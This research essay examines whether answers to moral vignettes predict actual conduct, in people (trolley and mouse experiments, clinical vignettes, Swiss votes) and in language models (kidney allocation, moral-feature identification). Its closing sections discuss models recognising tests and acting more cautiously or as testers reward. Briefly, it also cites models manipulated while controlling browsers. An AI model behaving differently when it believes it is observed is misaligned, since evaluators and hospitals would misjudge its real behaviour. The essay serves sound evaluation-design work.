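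A model can respect patients' refusals equally often in its answers and its actions, even when its answers don't predict what it will do with a particular patient. Suppose a model answers questions about 20 refusals and later handles the same 20 cases as tasks. It respects the refusal in 15 cases each time, but only 11 of these are the same cases. As a result, it respects the refusal in 11 of the 15 tasks (73%) where it had answered that way, and in four of the five (80%) where it had answered that the refusal should be overridden.

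### Five mice or one

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether people's answers to trolley-style dilemmas predict a choice they believe to be real. Students in Belgium read ten dilemmas and rated, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for several. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came individually to a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages. An experimenter told them that five mice in one cage would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless they pressed a button to redirect it to a single mouse in the other cage. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of this situation and said whether they would press the button.

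| | Chose to shock the single mouse | Odds ratio for the battery score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described situation | 66% | 2.14 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Laboratory | 84% | 1.35 | 0.7 to 2.7 |

The odds ratio is the number by which the odds of pressing the button are multiplied for each one-unit increase in battery score, so 1 means no relation. The intervals are calculated from the published test statistics. The battery significantly predicted what people said they would do, but not what they did. Its Cronbach's alpha was .86, so low internal consistency can't explain the difference.

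Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical answers don't predict real behaviour. But Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show a significant difference between the groups. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this but reply that the study was too small for that test, with less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.

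They also argue that the laboratory group was large enough to reveal a relation as strong as the one in the other group. The interval in the table suggests otherwise, since it includes 2.14, the estimate for the other group. Only about 30 students in the laboratory declined to press the button, leaving few to compare with the rest. The experiment therefore can't settle whether the battery predicts the real choice less well than the imagined one. It gives better evidence that people misjudge how they would act, because a significantly larger share pressed the button in the laboratory than said they would in the written version.

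The battery and the laboratory also measured somewhat different things. In the battery, students judged what would be morally appropriate, but a person can think an action wrong and still do it. Battery scores did predict how students felt about their decision, as those who approved more of sacrificing one for many reported less doubt and discomfort.

### Shocks to people and lost bonuses

In a later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants faced a similar choice about people. Two volunteers would receive a painful electric shock unless the participant redirected it to a third, and this time the shocks were real. According to the abstract, answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately predict" behaviour. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". The study did find some relation, with a sample four times as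 large as the one in the mouse laboratory.

Each participant made the choice twice, and about a third switched, mostly to share the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second. Two-thirds repeating their choice is consistent with this, because if 80% of people pick a given option in each round, two unrelated choices will match in 68% of cases. If a person's previous act doesn't predict the next one, a questionnaire is unlikely to do much better. But the second decision was slightly different, because some of the volunteers had already been shocked, and a vignette that leaves out this history describes a different problem.

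In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier and gave them 15 trolley-style decisions about which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. One scenario, chosen at random, determined the actual payments. People who had always minimised deaths in the hypothetical dilemmas were more likely to always minimise lost bonuses (one-tailed p = .003). Those who had at least once let the larger number die were more likely to let the larger number of bonuses be lost (p = .035).

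It is impressive that any relation lasted so long, given that people reverse about 14% of such judgements within a week. But a small p-value doesn't mean the relation is strong, and only a dollar was at stake. About 80% of the sample came from the top and bottom quarters of a personality measure, so the relation may be weaker in the general population.

The type of outcome may also matter. Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had compared real and imagined trolley problems before the mouse study. In one of their experiments, the choices affected how charitable meals for children were distributed. Bostyn and Roets suggest that their own results may have differed because taking away a benefit isn't the same as inflicting pain on a creature in the room.

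### Doctors and Swiss voters

Vignettes have a better record in medicine, at least for measuring the quality of care. The usual benchmark there is the standardized patient, a trained actor. *Quality of care* explains that the actor visits a clinic unannounced, describes the symptoms of a particular condition and afterwards completes a checklist of what the doctor did. John Peabody and colleagues compared this benchmark with two cheaper methods, written vignettes and patients' records. According to *Vignette Research Methodology*, the vignettes came closer than the records to the quality of care the actors observed.

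Peabody's vignettes tested whether a doctor would ask the right questions, order the right tests and prescribe the right treatment, as judged against medical evidence. A doctor who forgets to ask about chest pain in a vignette may well forget in the clinic too, but a researcher can't infer from this whether she would overrule a patient who refuses surgery. Peabody's result also doesn't necessarily extend to all of medicine. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* notes that earlier research had not validated vignettes for complex emergencies, such as the amputation case.

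Doctors may also know what to do and not do it. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* examines this problem in rural China. In 97 visits by actors posing as patients with symptoms of diabetes, clinicians completed on average only 17% of the recommended questions and examinations, and about a third gave the correct treatment. A vignette score can't show how much of their knowledge clinicians will use in ordinary practice.

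Jens Hainmueller and colleagues (2015) compared survey answers with real votes on a question that bears on ethics, whether to grant foreigners citizenship. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide citizenship applications by referendum, and voters received a short official description of each applicant. The researchers gave survey respondents similar descriptions of imaginary applicants. The applicants' characteristics had much the same effects on the survey answers as on the real votes, and the match was closest when respondents compared two applicants side by side.

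These vignettes probably succeeded partly because they resembled the real task. Swiss voters and survey respondents both read a few facts about a stranger and marked a choice. Doctors had treated many patients like the ones in Peabody's vignettes, whereas the Belgian students had probably never decided which mouse should receive a shock. The outcomes were also broader than the mouse study's single button press per person. A clinical score covers many separate actions, and the Swiss comparison averages over many voters, so individual lapses partly cancel.

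But the Swiss result doesn't show that a survey can predict how an individual will vote. Some people could be harsher in the survey than in the voting booth and others more lenient, leaving the overall pattern unchanged. A hospital that installs a single model needs to know how that model will behave. Unlike a voter, the model can be observed on thousands of cases.

### Three gaps

When researchers report that a language model's values don't match its behaviour, they may be describing any of three gaps. The amputation vignette can illustrate two of them, and a shortage of hospital beds the other:

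| Gap | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Between abstract value and vignette choice | Autonomy is the most important principle | In the vignette, the team should amputate |
| Between judgement and consequence within a vignette | This patient is responsible for his illness | His responsibility should not affect who gets the bed |
| Between vignette choice and action | The team should accept her refusal | The model books the operation |

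Page's psychology students showed the gap between abstract values and vignette choices. Hua Shen and colleagues (2025) reported a similar mismatch in language models, which they called a "value-action gap". *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes this line of research as comparing the values models state with their choices in written scenarios. The "action" is therefore another answer to a hypothetical question. Such a mismatch is a good reason not to rely on a values questionnaire, but it can't show whether scenario choices predict what a model does.

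The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model can work out what a user values. It shows the model a user's choices in which a value and a style always appear together, such as avoiding harm and formal language, and then separates the two. The models it tested followed the style more often than the value. A model that makes this mistake might serve its user badly, but the mistake doesn't show whether the model acts on its own stated values.

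### Responsible, but with an equal chance

In August 2026, Hosseini and colleagues reported a study of the gap between judgement and consequence. They tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout. They ran seven of the models both with and without reasoning, which made 19 configurations. Each configuration acted as a study participant in ten separate sessions per condition, and the researchers compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

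In the main scenarios, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked or used drugs. (One set of scenarios added a poor diet.) Asked whether Patient B was responsible for the behaviour, people gave an average of 4.42 on a five-point scale, and the models 4.43. Their decisions about the kidney were very different:

| Respondents | Gave the kidney to Patient A |
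|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with reasoning | 9.4% |

Most configurations almost always chose to allocate the kidney at random. They also rated allocating it on the basis of Patient B's behaviour as unfair, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. But Llama 4 Scout nearly always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4 mini chose Patient B about 20% of the time, which hardly any people did.

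The preference for a random decision remained when the researchers called the third option "flip a coin", when they left out the questions about responsibility, and when they changed the kidney to lung cancer treatment or a hip replacement. Turning reasoning on led most of the models to attribute more responsibility to Patient B, but did not make them more willing to act on it. In their written reasoning, models that rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose a random decision mostly acknowledged his responsibility first, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

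The models' decisions followed from their judgements together with a view about fairness, so it would be wrong to call this hypocrisy. A doctor can likewise believe that a smoker caused his own illness and also that hospitals shouldn't punish people for smoking. Hosseini and colleagues make the same point, describing the models as consistent but committed to a different principle from most people. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the same pattern a "deficit" in turning moral knowledge into action, which doesn't fit that description.

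Responsibility and allocation were still connected to some extent. When Patient B had known the risks of his behaviour, models without reasoning gave the kidney to Patient A in 37.4% of cases. When he hadn't known and had no easy way of finding out, the figure fell to 12.6%. People's allocations depended much less on what he could have known.

These results mainly show that, for predicting conduct, questions about blame are a poor substitute for questions about what to do. A battery that asked only who was responsible would have shown almost no difference between models and people. Predicting from these results that models will generally favour lotteries would also be risky, because models rarely chose to flip a coin in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, an earlier study by an overlapping team. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to their scenarios, in which the two patients are identical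 apart from the behaviour. Real transplant candidates differ in age, urgency and much else, so even this very stable preference may seldom apply.

### From an answer to an action

The kidney study recorded answers but no actions. To measure how much a model's actions differ from its choices in vignettes, a researcher would have to present the same decision once as a question and once as a task in which the model can act on it.

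Some research indirectly addresses whether models act as they say they would. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' preferences didn't affect how well they worked. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to manipulate once they were controlling a web browser. A model that refuses a request in conversation may therefore not refuse it when using tools. But the study concerned deliberate manipulation, and a model that gives in to a manipulator might still act as it said it would in a dilemma where no one is manipulating it.

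A direct test could use the amputation case. In the question version, the model reads the vignette and recommends a choice. In the task version, the model is asked to organise the patient's care for the day using a simulated hospital system, where her record contains the same facts. It can book an operating theatre, order antibiotics, record a refusal or message a colleague. The researcher would run both versions many times across several dozen cases, then check whether the model's answer to each question predicts its action in the matching task better than its overall tendency does.

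The task version gives the model options that the vignette deliberately removes. The model could ask a psychiatrist to assess the woman's capacity, or call her daughter, and so choose neither of the printed answers. A good doctor might do the same, so the researcher couldn't count it as a failure to act on a stated value. The researcher could score it separately, or block those options and accept a less realistic task. Forced choices between closely balanced options, as in VALUEPRISM, may predict little about conduct because a model at work would rarely face only two options.

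A task can also ask for something different from what the vignette asks for. A user who says "book the theatre for three o'clock" hasn't asked for moral advice, and a model may reasonably assume that the team has already dealt with the patient's consent. If the model books the operation, we can't tell whether it gives autonomy little weight or trusts the team. Adding a note to the record that the team hasn't discussed the patient's refusal would help to distinguish these explanations.

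### When nobody points out what matters

A model has to notice a refusal before it can respect it. Nearly every sentence in the amputation vignette matters, and the question at the end makes clear that a decision is needed, whereas in a real record the refusal might be one line in a nurse's note among hundreds of others. Kilov and colleagues describe how vignette writers pick out what matters in advance by leaving out irrelevant details, using verbs such as "steal" or "save" that show what is at stake, and ending with a dilemma. *Effect of response format for clinical vignettes on reporting quality* notes a similar problem in medicine, where multiple-choice questions can give doctors cues and so overestimate how well they perform in practice.

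Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much models depend on this help. They had models and members of the public identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 assessors in each experiment then compared pairs of answers. The first experiment used 12 published vignettes, and the second used 12 new ones with irrelevant details mixed in and morally loaded language removed. The table shows the fitted statistical model's estimates of how often an assessor would judge that each language model's answer identified the relevant features better than the human answer.

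| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four models beat the human answers on the published vignettes, but none did on the new ones, where three did worse. Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", though the percentages are mostly within ten points of an even split. In the second experiment, no model differed clearly from people in the later steps of giving reasons and reaching a conclusion, so any weakness seems to lie mainly in picking out and weighing the relevant facts.

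The researchers chose the best of several human answers for each vignette, so the models were compared with better-than-average humans. This makes the models' results in the first experiment more impressive and their results in the second less worrying. The assessors also judged by their own impressions, and Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that writing style may have influenced them. The second experiment included answers from professional philosophers, who did no better than the public on any question. Either expertise makes no difference to these skills or the assessors couldn't recognise it.

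Unlike the old vignettes, the new ones contained distracting details and couldn't have appeared in the models' training data, so it is also unclear why the models did worse on them. A fairer test would use two versions of every case, new and published, one with the relevant facts made obvious and one with them buried. If burying the facts lowered scores equally in both sets, distraction would be the better explanation. All six models are now out of date, and newer ones may be better at finding a relevant line in a long record. But vignettes that make the relevant facts obvious still can't show whether a respondent would have found them.

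### When a model recognises the test

A language model may recognise a test because the particular case is familiar or because the situation as a whole looks like one.

A model that already knows a case may give a stock answer, which may predict nothing about how it would handle unfamiliar patients. Kilov and colleagues wrote new cases partly for this reason. Hosseini and colleagues adapted theirs from published studies, so some of the models they tested may have already encountered similar scenarios, along with ethicists' arguments about them. New cases solve the problem only for a while, because once published, they can end up in the training data of later models.

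A model can also recognise that it is being tested, even when the case is new. Two patients who are identical except for one bad habit, or a hospital record with a single ethical problem, look invented by a researcher. A model that takes a situation for a test might act more cautiously than usual, or do whatever it has learned that testers reward. It could do so without anything like an intention to deceive. Models do respond to the kind of task they seem to have been given, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they gave models posts with no instructions.

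Psychologists face the same difficulty with people. On average, participants in the mouse experiment said they had been 55% sure that no shocks would follow, though only 12 of 198 had been completely certain. They said this during the debriefing that revealed the truth, so hindsight may have raised the average. Leaving out the 12 didn't change the results, and most participants had felt very uncomfortable, which suggests they took the choice seriously.

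A researcher can vary how artificial a situation looks while keeping the relevant facts the same. One version of the amputation case might use a sparse record from a hospital with an invented-sounding name, and another might use a long, untidy record like those the model handles at work. If the model books the operation in one version and not in the other, its score on either version applies only to situations that look like that version. This comparison is more informative than asking the model whether it thought it was being tested, because the question itself suggests a test and the model's reply may not describe what influenced its earlier behaviour.

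When an experiment compares a model's answer to a hypothetical question with its conduct in a task, the two may agree only because the model recognised both as tests and was careful each time. Their agreement then wouldn't predict how the model treats real patients. A hospital could check by recording what the vignettes predict before it starts using the model, then comparing those predictions with the model's actual bookings for patients who refuse surgery, while a member of staff approves each booking before it takes effect.
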